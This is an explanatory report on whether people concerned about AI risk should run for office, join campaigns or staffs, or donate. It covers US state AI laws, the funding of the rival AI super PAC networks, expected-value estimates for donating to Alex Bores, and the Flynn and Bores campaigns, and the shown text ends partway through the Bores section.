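# Should people concerned about AI risk run for office or work in electoral politics?

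## AI laws, super PACs and who funds them

Some Americans who fear severe harm from advanced AI now try to reduce the danger through elections. Most of them come from AI safety, a field that tries to prevent such harm by doing technical research and getting legislatures to regulate the companies that build AI. They can run for office, work on someone else's campaign, or join a legislator's staff, where they help draft bills and brief the legislator on them. They can also give money, either to a candidate, up to a federal limit of $3,500 per election in 2026, or to an outside group, with no limit.

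People in the field disagree about whether electoral work is worth doing. Supporters point to the handful of legislators who have turned AI safety proposals into law, and to the companies and investors who spend heavily to stop them. Doubters answer that campaigns take years and money, that public political activity can hurt a person's reputation, and that a cause voters associate with one party loses the other's support. Knowing which laws are at stake and who funds each side helps in judging these arguments.

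### Three state bills

The AI laws discussed here are state laws, because Congress has not passed a general one. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) described federal AI legislation as stalled in July, with lawmakers still working out how to approach it. The nearest federal equivalent is a White House accord that technology executives signed in September. It is voluntary and relies on the companies to police themselves (Anastasakos, *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, 2026).

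SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in 2024, was the strictest of the three bills. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 computing operations. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and build in a way to shut the model down completely. The bill barred developers from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million. It also required a yearly compliance check by an outside auditor and allowed the state's attorney general to sue. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings.

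Wiener then introduced SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It drops the earlier bill's shutdown requirement, compulsory audit and bar on risky releases, and is mainly about disclosure. The largest developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the penalty for a violation can reach $1 million.

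New York's RAISE Act was also weakened, but only after the legislature had passed it. The version passed in June 2025 barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat offence. Governor Kathy Hochul then pressed lawmakers to weaken the reporting rules and the penalties. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reported that these changes brought the law closer to California's. Hochul signed it in December 2025. The law now requires developers to publish information on their safeguards and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and it caps fines at $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat offence.

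Both states kept the duty to disclose but dropped the power to stop a release. Complying costs little for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and it is hard to believe that anyone would spend nine figures on elections merely to avoid publishing a safety framework. The spending makes more sense as an attempt to influence the next round of bills.

That is also why preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, is so important. A developer trains one model and sells it in all fifty states, so one large, strict state can in effect set the rule for the whole country. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports the industry's complaint that fifty different regimes would slow development and give China an advantage. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. OpenAI and Andreessen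 Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in it, had supported the idea, according to Fortune (2025). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

The moratorium would have overridden state AI laws without replacing them, and much of the dispute is about that gap. Steve Scalise, the Republican House majority leader, called overriding state laws "the foundation of anything we do", according to CNBC. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who helps lead his party's House commission on AI, saw bipartisan disapproval of "preempting with nothing". Few people in the dispute reject a national standard outright, but they disagree about how strong it must be before states give up their own laws. The members of the next few Congresses will decide that.

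### The crypto precedent

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections. It may not give to candidates or coordinate with their campaigns (SiliconANGLE, 2025), so it buys its own advertisements and mail. Super PACs date from 2010, when the Supreme Court's decision in *Citizens United v. FEC* allowed corporations unlimited independent spending on elections. A super PAC must name its donors, but a 501(c)(4) nonprofit does not have to, and it can pass money to a super PAC, whose filings then show only the nonprofit's name. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), which argues for tighter limits on these practices, uses the common term "dark money" for groups that spend without disclosing their sources. Both of the main AI networks include such a group.

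They also share a model that Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies and investors, worked out in 2024. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how the group built up a huge fund, used it to punish candidates who favoured regulation the industry disliked, and gave to allies or possible allies in both parties. It targeted very few candidates for punishment. Fairshake spent $10 million, by Fortune's count, against Katie Porter, a Democrat who then lost a Senate primary in California, and about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, the Democratic senator from Ohio and a crypto sceptic, who lost that November. The advertisements did not have to mention crypto, and those against Porter did not.

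It is doubtful that the money beat either of them. Brown lost by under four points in a state that Donald Trump carried by eleven, a good result for a Democrat facing any amount of advertising. Fairshake still claimed credit, saying, "Thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate" (White 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

Boasting about its results is part of how Fairshake influences legislators. They cannot easily tell whether $40 million spent against them would end their careers, so voting the industry's way is safer. To make the threat look reliable, Fairshake also spent smaller sums supporting many candidates who were going to win anyway, then published its success rate, which it put at 91% for 2024. In the next Congress, a major bill on stablecoins, which are crypto tokens pegged to a currency, became law. CNBC presents the law as the return on Fairshake's spending.

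Fairshake's attack on Brown also led Ron Conway, an investor who had given the group $500,000, to break with it. According to Sludge (2025), the attack came just as Conway was about to meet Brown's party leader, Chuck Schumer, to try to advance a crypto bill.

A Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or about 92%. White found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races, not much better than chance. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million had gone to backing candidates who lost. Brown ran again in Ohio, for JD Vance's former seat, and won, although the industry spent $64 million to defeat him.

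Such money may still be useful, since a result of 10 out of 18 could also have happened if the spending moved a few close races in a bad year for Republicans. But the result makes the PACs less threatening. White argues that much of their leverage in Congress came from fear of their dominance, and a senator's win against $64 million in spending gives others less reason to be afraid.

### Leading the Future and Public First

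Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and openly copied this model. It promised more than $100 million and a set of super PACs and nonprofits that would support friendly candidates and oppose the rest, according to its press release, reproduced in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). Two strategists run it, one from each party: Zac Moffatt, whose firm works for Republicans, and Josh Vlasto, once Schumer's press secretary. It backs Democrats through its affiliate Think Big and Republicans through another, American Mission. A nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, runs issue advertisements and, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025), does not have to disclose its donors.

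Reporters often loosely call this the OpenAI network, but OpenAI is not on the list of founding supporters. Those listed are Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and one AI company, Perplexity, which makes a search engine. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the venture firm's founders, have given $25 million each, according to filings cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The Brockmans promised $50 million in all and delivered half, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the autumn he told OpenAI's staff there were no plans to give the rest, calling the matter "so much of a distraction". Employees had pushed for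 the retreat, and *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) traces the argument through the company's internal messages. Employee pressure is left off the usual lists of ways to influence politics, but here it took $25 million out of one side's budget, more than most donors could ever give the other.

Such promises may also explain why reported totals for the network vary. Its leaders told CNBC that they had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, while WYSU reported just over $75 million in July 2026.

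Leading the Future says it does not oppose regulation. It says it will fight policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority", and it wants one national framework. Vlasto told CNBC that the group is not against state laws and cited its support for the RAISE Act. But the group supports the version of the act that Hochul signed, and it spent about $8 million opposing the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the assemblyman who had sponsored a stronger version.

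The rival network, Public First, is centred on a nonprofit called Public First Action. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, helps lead the nonprofit, which has ties to three super PACs: the bipartisan Public First PAC, Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans. It has also announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

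Public First Action's best-known donor is Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic (2026) announced a first gift of $20 million in February, saying that "vast resources" had gone to groups on the other side. It listed the aims it shares with Public First Action: transparency from AI developers, export controls on advanced chips, rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks, and no preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. Carson told CNBC that preemption would be a natural part of the constitutional order if there were a "comprehensive federal approach".

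Anthropic gave a second $20 million in July and stated that neither gift may be used to influence the election of any candidate. On paper, this separates the company's money from that of its people. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to Public First PAC, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). But in the second quarter of 2026, Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC. If Anthropic's money pays for the nonprofit's public education, other donors' money is free for elections, and the restriction affects whose money is spent on elections more than how much is spent.

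Those other donors are mostly anonymous. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June. Anthropic had given a quarter of that. Carson has said the other donors include employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X, but the group does not name them and the law does not require it to. People in AI safety who object to dark money in politics would therefore be objecting to a good deal of their own side's funding.

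The nonprofit also distorts comparisons of the two sides' strength, because the safety side keeps its money there and moves it when it is needed for a race. Axios concluded in July that the safety side was far behind, based on super PAC filings that showed $31.5 million in Leading the Future's account and only about $2 million across the three Public First committees. Those filings leave out the money held in the nonprofit. Campaign Legal Center's total for the industry, over $180 million, is misleading because it combines Anthropic's restricted gifts with Andreessen's and Horowitz's unrestricted ones, even though they don't fund the same things.

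White told WYSU that the contest "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Anthropic denies that the policies serve its interests, and says they would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. Both accounts could be true. Either way, a candidate or staff member who takes this network's help will have to defend a connection to an AI company, and opponents will say little about the legal limits on what the company's gifts could fund.

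### Meta in the states

Meta, the owner of Facebook, instead gives as a company and focuses on state legislatures, where the bills have actually passed. It put $65 million into the effort. According to the summary on AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026), its declared purpose was to counter a flood of burdensome AI bills from state governments. The American Technology Excellence Project, which works across several states, received $45 million, and a California committee called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California received $20 million. Particle.news' *Meta Launches $65 Million State-Level Election Effort to Back Pro‑AI Candidates* lists two more committees: Forge the Future Project for Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow for Democrats, with Texas and Illinois as the first targets.

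In Texas, Forge the Future spent more than $1.2 million ahead of the March Republican primary. Texas Scorecard found in the committee's reports that the largest share, about $495,000, promoted Kelly Hancock, a candidate for state comptroller. In California, Meta's committee spent about $1.2 million on Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor. Anastasakos, relaying the *New York Times*, reports that the American Technology Excellence Project then returned $22 million to Meta in July and August, and the California committee returned another $3 million. A spokesperson called these "adjustments" and would not say more.

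Meta's clearest successes came through another committee, California Leads, which it funds with Google. Wolffe (2026) reports in *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires' spending in down-ballot races* that California Leads spent $17 million supporting moderate Democrats against more progressive ones. Grow California, whose main donors are the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen and the venture capitalist Tim Draper, spent $24 million for the same purpose. Almost all of both groups' candidates won, and at least nine business-backed Democrats will enter the legislature.

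Some of these bets were riskier than Fairshake's. Ada Briceño, a labour leader running for an Assembly seat in Orange and Los Angeles counties, had the state party's endorsement and, according to her own polling, a solid lead over her nearest Democratic rival, Mark Pulido. Between April and the June primary, outside groups spent $9.2 million attacking her and promoting him, most of it from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen. Pulido's own campaign spent $600,000. Briceño lost, and she is sure that the money decided the race. Her word and an internal poll are weak evidence, but the size of the outside spending relative to Pulido's own makes her claim easier to believe than Fairshake's about Brown. An Ohio Senate race already gets heavy advertising, and most voters know which party they want. In an Assembly primary between two little-known Democrats, $9 million can pay for most of what voters hear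 about the candidates.

The donors don't fall into clear camps on AI, either. Larsen also spent $3.3 million supporting Bores. But a legislature like California's, which passed SB 1047 and SB 53, can shape AI law, and campaigns for its seats cost far less than campaigns for Congress. People deciding where to run or donate have to take into account that the industry noticed this before they did.

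## Deciding whether to run, work as staff or give money

### The rationalist norm and MIRI's turn to policy

AI safety grew partly out of the rationalists, an online community that studies how people can reason better, and many rationalists have avoided politics. The usual reference is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007), which argues that once people know which side they are on, they defend every argument for it and attack every argument against it, even if they weigh evidence fairly at work. His example was a standard problem in AI research, in which all Quakers are pacifists, no Republicans are, and Richard Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. He argued that the political content distracts students from the logic and may make Republicans among them feel unwelcome.

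The advice that followed was about teaching and conversation. Yudkowsky recommended that anyone making a point about reasoning pick an example from outside current politics, or from somewhere as remote as the French Revolution. He added that he was not saying "we should be apolitical" and called politics an important domain in which to apply one's rationality. None of this counts against taking a campaign job. *The Only Option Left* (2025), a later rationalist essay, blames readers for turning the advice into a rule that smart people avoid politics, and argues that they became worse at political reasoning as a result. The essay gives this claim only about 60% confidence and does not check it by counting posts.

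Yudkowsky's own institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has since moved into policy. He co-founded it in 2000, and for years it focused on research and on reaching technical people. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI's aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

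Bourgon gave two reasons. The first was that MIRI had lost hope that researchers would learn in time to make such systems reliably pursue what people want. MIRI's own research push, begun in 2017, had "largely failed" by 2020. The second was that the public and policymakers had been more receptive than MIRI expected. At a Senate forum Bourgon attended in 2023, Chuck Schumer opened by asking everyone how likely AI was to lead to doomsday.

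MIRI did not expect the new strategy to work, but thought the alternatives were even less likely to. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed in a footnote. She argued that MIRI was better at research and that technical evidence aimed at government advisers and AI companies would achieve more than public advocacy. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that MIRI would gain little influence and would discourage people from doing technical work.

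Two years later the sceptics have some support. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), a newsletter, lists an op-ed, television appearances and a draft treaty. It also quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who held a forum on the subject in April, lamenting that the Senate had had "no serious discussion about this existential threat". MIRI's turn is a weak precedent for electoral work anyway. As a 501(c)(3) charity, MIRI may not support or oppose candidates, and it asks its readers to write to their representatives rather than run for office themselves.

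### Neyman's estimate for the Bores campaign

Eric Neyman, a researcher who has written for years about political giving, made the most explicit attempt to calculate whether electoral work is worthwhile. In October 2025, on the day Alex Bores announced his run for Congress in Manhattan, Neyman urged people worried about AI to give Bores the legal maximum of $7,000, half for the primary and half for the general election.

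Neyman gave Bores a 20% chance of winning, but the value of a donation depends on how likely the result is to be close. The seat is safely Democratic, so only the primary mattered, and Neyman expected about 90,000 people to vote in it. He used a rough statistical model to estimate a 1.6% chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes. He guessed that $300 of advertising would gain one vote. An extra $300,000 would then gain 1,000 votes and turn those narrow losses into wins. This would raise Bores's chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points, at a cost of about $190,000 per point.

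Neyman thought money given on launch day was worth two and a half times as much, because a big first-day total attracts endorsements and discourages rivals. That lowered his cost estimate to $75,000 per point. He then raised it by about a tenth, to $85,000, because strong fundraising might provoke Leading the Future to spend more. He put a 50% chance on the true figure being between $40,000 and $170,000.

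The other half of the estimate concerns what a win would do to existential risk, the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential:

5% × 10% × 2% × 2 = 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000

The 5% is the difference in risk between a US government that handles AI wisely and one that handles it unwisely. The 10% is Congress's share of the government's importance here. The 2% is how much better Congress would be on AI with Bores in it. Neyman doubled the result because he expected Bores to have about half of his influence outside Congress, for instance as a cabinet secretary.

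All four numbers are guesses. The vote model at least starts from past turnout, although Neyman warned readers not to put much trust in the $300 either. Because the factors multiply, if any one of the percentages is ten times too high, the cut shrinks to 1 in 50,000. Dropping the doubling only halves it, to 1 in 10,000. The 2% looks the most doubtful. If all 535 members of Congress had equal influence, each would have just under 0.2%, so Neyman was assuming that Bores would have more influence on AI than ten ordinary members. That is possible for someone who might be the only member to put AI safety first, but it is a lot to expect of a newcomer.

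How much a tenfold error matters depends on what else the donor would do with the money. On the October figures, a $3,500 donation cuts the risk by about 1 in 12 million. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, that donation saves about 660 lives in expectation, at about $5 each. If one factor were ten times smaller, the cost would be about $50 per life, still far below what the best global health charities need to save one.

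There is much less room for error in the comparison with other AI safety work. In December, Neyman rated gifts to Bores about 25 times as good as gifts to standard AI safety charities such as the Long-Term Future Fund, or about 10 times as good for donors who care only about preventing an AI takeover. If Bores would improve Congress by 0.2% instead of 2%, gifts to him would be only about 2.5 times as good, and no better for donors who care only about preventing a takeover.

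By April 2026, a donation did much less to improve Bores's chances. In *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026), Neyman put those chances higher, at 30%, but estimated that $3,500 would now add only a little over 0.01 percentage points, down from 0.04 at launch. A full point therefore cost about $350,000. Neyman explained that campaigns had no more fundraising reports to publish before the primary, so a gift no longer signalled strength. The race had stayed close, which made each vote about one and a half times as valuable. But Bores and the outside groups had so much more money than expected that an extra dollar had much less effect. Neyman now thought $3,500 would gain five votes, down from his earlier estimate of twelve.

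So Bores had become more likely to win, but each additional donation did less to improve his chances, which is what matters to a donor. Neyman still called the campaign the best opportunity available, partly because he now valued a win more. His contacts in Washington had told him that advisers were warning members of Congress to avoid AI safety for fear of Leading the Future, and a win for Bores would weaken that threat.

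The revision does more to undermine a comparison Neyman made in October between electing Bores and training people for government work. At $85,000 a point, a win was equivalent to $8.5 million, which by his "admittedly wild guess" could start about ten careers in AI governance. He thought ten such careers were worth less than having Bores in Congress, though perhaps not ten times less. At $350,000 a point, the equivalent is $35 million, enough to start about forty careers, and the campaign is no longer obviously the better use of the money.

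### Seeking office or influencing officials

Effective altruists debated whether to try to elect their own candidates in 2022, after Carrick Flynn, a researcher many of them had funded, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in Oregon. His supporters had hoped he would get a federal pandemic prevention plan through Congress. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the movement should give up trying to elect its own candidates and influence officials already in power.

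Part of the case was that new members of Congress achieve little. Of the 101 who entered the House in the most recent full Congress, only 14 were the main sponsor of a bill that passed. The Tea Party on the right and the "Squad" on the left had both sent well-known newcomers to Congress, and neither achieved its central goals. Elected effective altruists would also have to vote on every issue, which would make the movement a faction of one party and give their opponents a reason to attack it.

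On this view, the movement's main political advantage was that nobody opposed it. Most policy disputes resemble a tug-of-war between two teams, and someone who pulls the rope sideways meets little resistance. The argument concerned a movement that runs and funds many candidates, and was compatible with individuals running. It also included a recommendation to take congressional staff jobs, which hardly anyone had mentioned after Flynn's defeat.

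One reader answered that the case for seeking office might be much stronger in other countries. A fuller reply comes from *US electoral politics*, which Sam Roth wrote in March 2026 for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to work on the world's most serious problems. It mainly argues that individuals matter most in safe seats, where the primary decides who takes office. A different Democrat in Scott Wiener's seat would probably not have written SB 1047. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, leads the House's AI task force because he has a master's degree in AI, so a typical Republican in his place would not have led it.

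Wiener's case also supports the other side, because he was already a state senator when he took up AI, so advocates gained a champion without having to elect one. The count of 14 successful sponsors understates members' influence, since they can get provisions into bills that someone else sponsors. Neyman thought a representative who put AI safety first could plausibly get $1 billion for it into one of the huge annual spending bills.

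The claim that nobody opposes the cause has held up least well. Leading the Future and Meta have since committed well over $100 million to elections, largely in response to state bills. Those bills came from advocates working with sitting legislators, so avoiding elections would not have prevented the opposition.

### Candidates, campaign workers and congressional staff

80,000 Hours now recommends electoral work to people who suit it, but warns that most campaigns lose. Running takes months or years of full-time work, often unpaid, and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars even in a small race. Candidates typically get only a few chances to run before others stop seeing them as viable. Roth suggests looking for offices that few others want, and notes that six candidates for California's Assembly had no primary opponent in 2024. But the Assembly has 80 seats, and some of those six presumably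 ran alone because they were hard to beat. Outside groups also put $9.2 million into a single Assembly primary in 2026, which suggests that a seat with little competition can later attract a lot of it.

A candidate needs to enjoy talking to strangers all day, ask them for money, and put up with public scrutiny of their family. Campaign staff need to be adaptable and work hard, but they don't need particular credentials. Roth thinks people who are a little wary of politics may do better, because they are less prone to "value drift", in which someone who works inside a party gradually adopts its priorities. Yudkowsky had a similar worry. Value drift seems a more serious problem for someone whose salary and friends depend on the party than for someone arguing online.

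Campaigns are the quickest way to get involved. A volunteer can start within weeks, and the election is on a fixed date within a year or two, which matters to anyone who expects AI to become dangerous soon. Influence over legislation takes longer to build. A new member of Congress has little say over committee posts or floor time. Staff hired straight from college usually spend a year or two on administration and constituents' letters before doing legislative work, according to 80,000 Hours' *Congressional staffing*, an older guide that relies on pay data from 2013. People with a doctorate or experience in a policy area can start at a higher level, sometimes on a committee's staff.

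The best staff jobs carry a lot of influence. Senator Ted Kennedy estimated that staff did 95% of the detailed work of drafting and negotiating bills. Government employees told 80,000 Hours of individual aides on appropriations committees who had raised or cut an agency's budget by $100 million or more. These are anecdotes from a few interviews, and 80,000 Hours admits in its guide that there is little systematic evidence. Aides also have to work within limits their member sets, sometimes on policies they think are bad. A more recent 80,000 Hours guide, *AI policy in the US government*, warns that this kind of work carries a higher risk of accidental harm than most other ways into AI governance.

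Staff work also leaves the most options open. Former aides move to federal agencies, think tanks and lobbying firms. Staff work is a less reliable way to become a legislator. Of the 535 members of the Congress elected in 2014, 102 had once been staff, but 80,000 Hours put the odds that a random former aide would ever be elected to Congress at 1 in 330, though the odds must be better for those who try.

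Campaign work often leads to staff jobs, since winners hire the people who helped them. Work on a losing campaign can also lead to one. Julie Chon, who had worked in finance, volunteered for John Kerry's unsuccessful presidential campaign in 2004 and made friends with two of his speechwriters. They helped her find a job at the Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee, which works to elect Democrats to the Senate, and she eventually joined the staff of the Senate Banking Committee. There she brought in experts who argued for regulating derivatives, and those rules became an important part of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 overhaul of financial regulation.

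Both kinds of job tie a person to a party. Someone who has worked for a Republican will find it harder to work for a Democrat, and vice versa. Aides lose their jobs when their member of Congress loses, and the more powerful posts go to the majority party. *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises people starting their careers not to specialise in AI so early that they miss out on general policy skills and contacts.

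### The Horizon fellowships

Fellowships let specialists enter policy work without first spending years answering letters. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Remco Zwetsloot founded in 2022, trains people with expertise in AI, biotechnology and similar fields. It then places them in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes a network of more than 100 fellows and alumni.

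Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), the grant-making organisation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave the first $2.9 million. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, gave another $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

In 2023 Politico reported that this money was paying the salaries of fellows in key Senate offices while Congress was working out how to regulate AI. Critics feared that a billionaire's network was directing Congress towards long-term dangers and away from immediate rules that would restrain technology companies. Open Philanthropy's early backing of OpenAI added to these fears.

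Supporters reply that Congress lacks expertise and has to get it from somewhere. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* presents Horizon as an answer to lawmakers' slow response to social media and the gig economy. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, written for donors, says that every fellow who has completed the programme has stayed in policy or public service.

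That record shows that the network's influence lasts, which will not reassure critics of that influence. The record is also weak evidence that the fellowships changed people's careers, because many fellows would have gone into policy anyway. In estimating the cost of starting a governance career, Neyman assumed that such programmes make the difference for only a low two-digit percentage of fellows.

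The fear that Horizon would distract Congress from restraining AI companies looks weaker now that AI investors are paying to defeat the sponsor of a catastrophic-risk law. The objection to private donors paying the salaries of people who help write laws is still fair, and a fellow should be ready to answer it.

The funder's reputation can cause problems in campaigns too. One reader of Neyman's April update proposed that Coefficient Giving fund a super PAC supporting Bores, to prove that AI safety was not a front for the industry. But the reader also worried that Coefficient Giving's involvement would turn populist critics of AI against Bores.

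### What a public donation costs the donor

Federal campaign donations are public, and a future government employer may look them up. Neyman believed that the Trump administration was applying loyalty tests for some jobs and probably counted donations to Democrats against applicants. Donations can also damage a donor's standing in their own party. When Wiener entered the race for Nancy Pelosi's seat before she had announced her retirement, Neyman told people in federal policy to consider waiting to donate, because backing a challenger to a powerful incumbent could hurt them.

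He estimated how much good a donor might forgo by hurting their chances of a government job. He gave a 50% chance that some future administration would discriminate between applicants based on their donations, and a 20% chance that it would then turn away a technical researcher who would otherwise have got the job, for a combined chance of 10%. He guessed that a typical AI safety researcher had a 5 to 10% chance of seeking a government job, and would do about 2% as much good there as Bores would in Congress. Multiplying these figures gives an expected loss equivalent to 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points of Bores's chance of winning. A $7,000 gift on launch day added about 0.08 points, so it was easily worth making.

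In April, however, $3,500 added about 0.01 points, so by the same arithmetic a technical researcher with no earlier donations to Democrats would have roughly broken even or lost by giving. Neyman put the chance of rejection twice as high, at 40%, for researchers in AI governance, who are also more likely to want a government job, so he thought the decision was close for them even in October.

*Considerations around career costs of political donations*, an essay for technical people, uses a points system to help readers decide whether to avoid donating to Democrats. Holding a security clearance adds 4 points, and being willing to work in the Trump administration adds 3. A past gift to Hillary Clinton, Joe Biden or Kamala Harris subtracts 2, and a public link to effective altruism or AI safety subtracts 1. Under this system, anyone who scores at least 11 should not give to Democrats, because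 they are a strong enough prospect for a Republican administration. The author, a technical researcher who consulted about seven policy people, admits that adding up points is "kind of silly" and that the reviewers disagreed about the threshold.

The author expects that government will at some point need between one and five very senior AI safety specialists, and finds it hard to imagine a need for more than 40 people in all. So most researchers who stay politically neutral to keep open the option of a job in Washington will never use it. The important jobs usually go to people who have already spent six months to a year making themselves known in policy circles.

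Small donations are the least worthwhile, because they leave the same public record as large ones and do little for the candidate. The essay suggests not bothering to give less than $500 a year, and Neyman thought giving $250 was not worth the downsides for most people in the field who had no recent record of giving to Democrats.

The people with the most reason not to donate are those seriously pursuing a policy career who would serve under a Republican president, and students who have not yet ruled that out. The essay adds people who want to be nonpartisan public intellectuals and people about to take finance jobs that restrict political giving. Another donation would do little further harm to the career prospects of someone who already has a record of donating to Democrats. Someone who could not bear to work for the current administration would also lose few opportunities under it by donating.

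## Running for Congress: the Flynn, Bores and Wiener campaigns

Donations and volunteering only matter if candidates who care about AI safety can win. Three of them have run well-funded campaigns for Congress, all as Democrats. Carrick Flynn lost in Oregon in 2022, Alex Bores lost in Manhattan in June 2026, and Scott Wiener won in San Francisco in November 2026.

### Carrick Flynn in Oregon

Flynn had helped found GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, and had written about superintelligent AI with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but he campaigned mainly on preventing pandemics. He grew up near the district, worked abroad for years, and moved back in 2020. He had never held office, and opponents pointed out that he had voted in only two of the previous 30 elections.

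Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX and a major donor to effective altruist causes, backed Flynn through a super PAC called Protect Our Future. Outside groups spent $12.3 million supporting Flynn and $1.7 million supporting Andrea Salinas, a third-term state legislator. Viewers could see three Flynn advertisements in an hour of television. Flynn finished second of nine candidates, with about half as many votes as Salinas.

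The money became the main criticism of Flynn. Rivals and a local news outlet portrayed him as the crypto industry's candidate, although he had shown little interest in crypto. The advertising also left voters unsure who he was. A Democratic organiser in the district recalled people asking what it meant that he had "directed a billion dollars to health programs". By the organiser's count, fewer than ten Oregonians outside Flynn's family had given to his campaign, while Salinas had more than 750 contributions from within the state.

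Flynn lost, although the usual statistics favored him. The political scientist Adam Bonica found in 2017 that the candidate who raises the most money usually wins a contested primary. One effective altruist applied Bonica's curve to Flynn's share of the money, about 90%, and got a win probability of about 85%. But donors normally prefer candidates who already look strong, so money is partly a sign of support, and money from one billionaire is very weak evidence of it. Bonica also thought early money worked by keeping candidates in the race and attracting help from party professionals, which takes far less than $12 million.

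Flynn's supporters concluded that someone with the same views could win after holding local office first, which seems reasonable. One of them went much further, guessing that over 30% of American effective altruists would have at least a 20% chance of reaching Congress if they devoted themselves to their local community. That guess is hard to support with Flynn's campaign, since he lost two to one with seven times the winner's outside money. The organiser thought the donors would have done more for pandemic prevention by taking the idea to Salinas.

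Some supporters also misread the betting odds, a mistake that anyone deciding whether to help a campaign could make. A betting market gave Flynn and Salinas about a 50% chance each, and they took this to mean that the race was close and a little more help could decide it. The odds could just as well have meant that nobody knew who was ahead.

Flynn's opponents never used his AI research or his ties to effective altruism against him, and some supporters took this as evidence that such campaigns would not hurt the movement. But his donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, turned out to be a much bigger liability than the campaign's ideas. FTX collapsed six months later, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023.

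### Alex Bores in Manhattan

Bores had much of what Flynn lacked. He was born and raised in the district and went to public school there, according to PoliticsNY's profile *Alex Bores*. He served in the state Assembly and had passed the RAISE Act.

His main rival, Micah Lasher, had even stronger local credentials. Lasher was also in the Assembly and had worked for Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Both men endorsed him, as did many of the district's Democratic clubs (Nichols, 2026, *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center*). Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act too, so voters who liked the law could choose either of them.

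Bores's donors were more scattered. City & State (2026) found in February that 16% of his donations came from Manhattan, and linked the pattern to his career in technology and to effective altruist networks on the West Coast. By early June, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* listed 56 donations from Anthropic employees, totaling $186,000, along with 30 from Google employees and 21 from OpenAI employees.

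Leading the Future made Bores its first target in November 2025. According to Common Dreams, he replied that if the industry feared regulation by people who understood it, "they are telling on themselves". The group's advertisements attacked his past job at Palantir, a data company that works for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). According to a summary on AI Directory, they claimed that he had supported the ICE contracts, while Bores said he had left the company because of them. Joe Lonsdale, a founding donor to Leading the Future, co-founded Palantir. Like Fairshake's advertisements against Katie Porter, the Palantir advertisements focused on the issue that would hurt the candidate most with Democrats.

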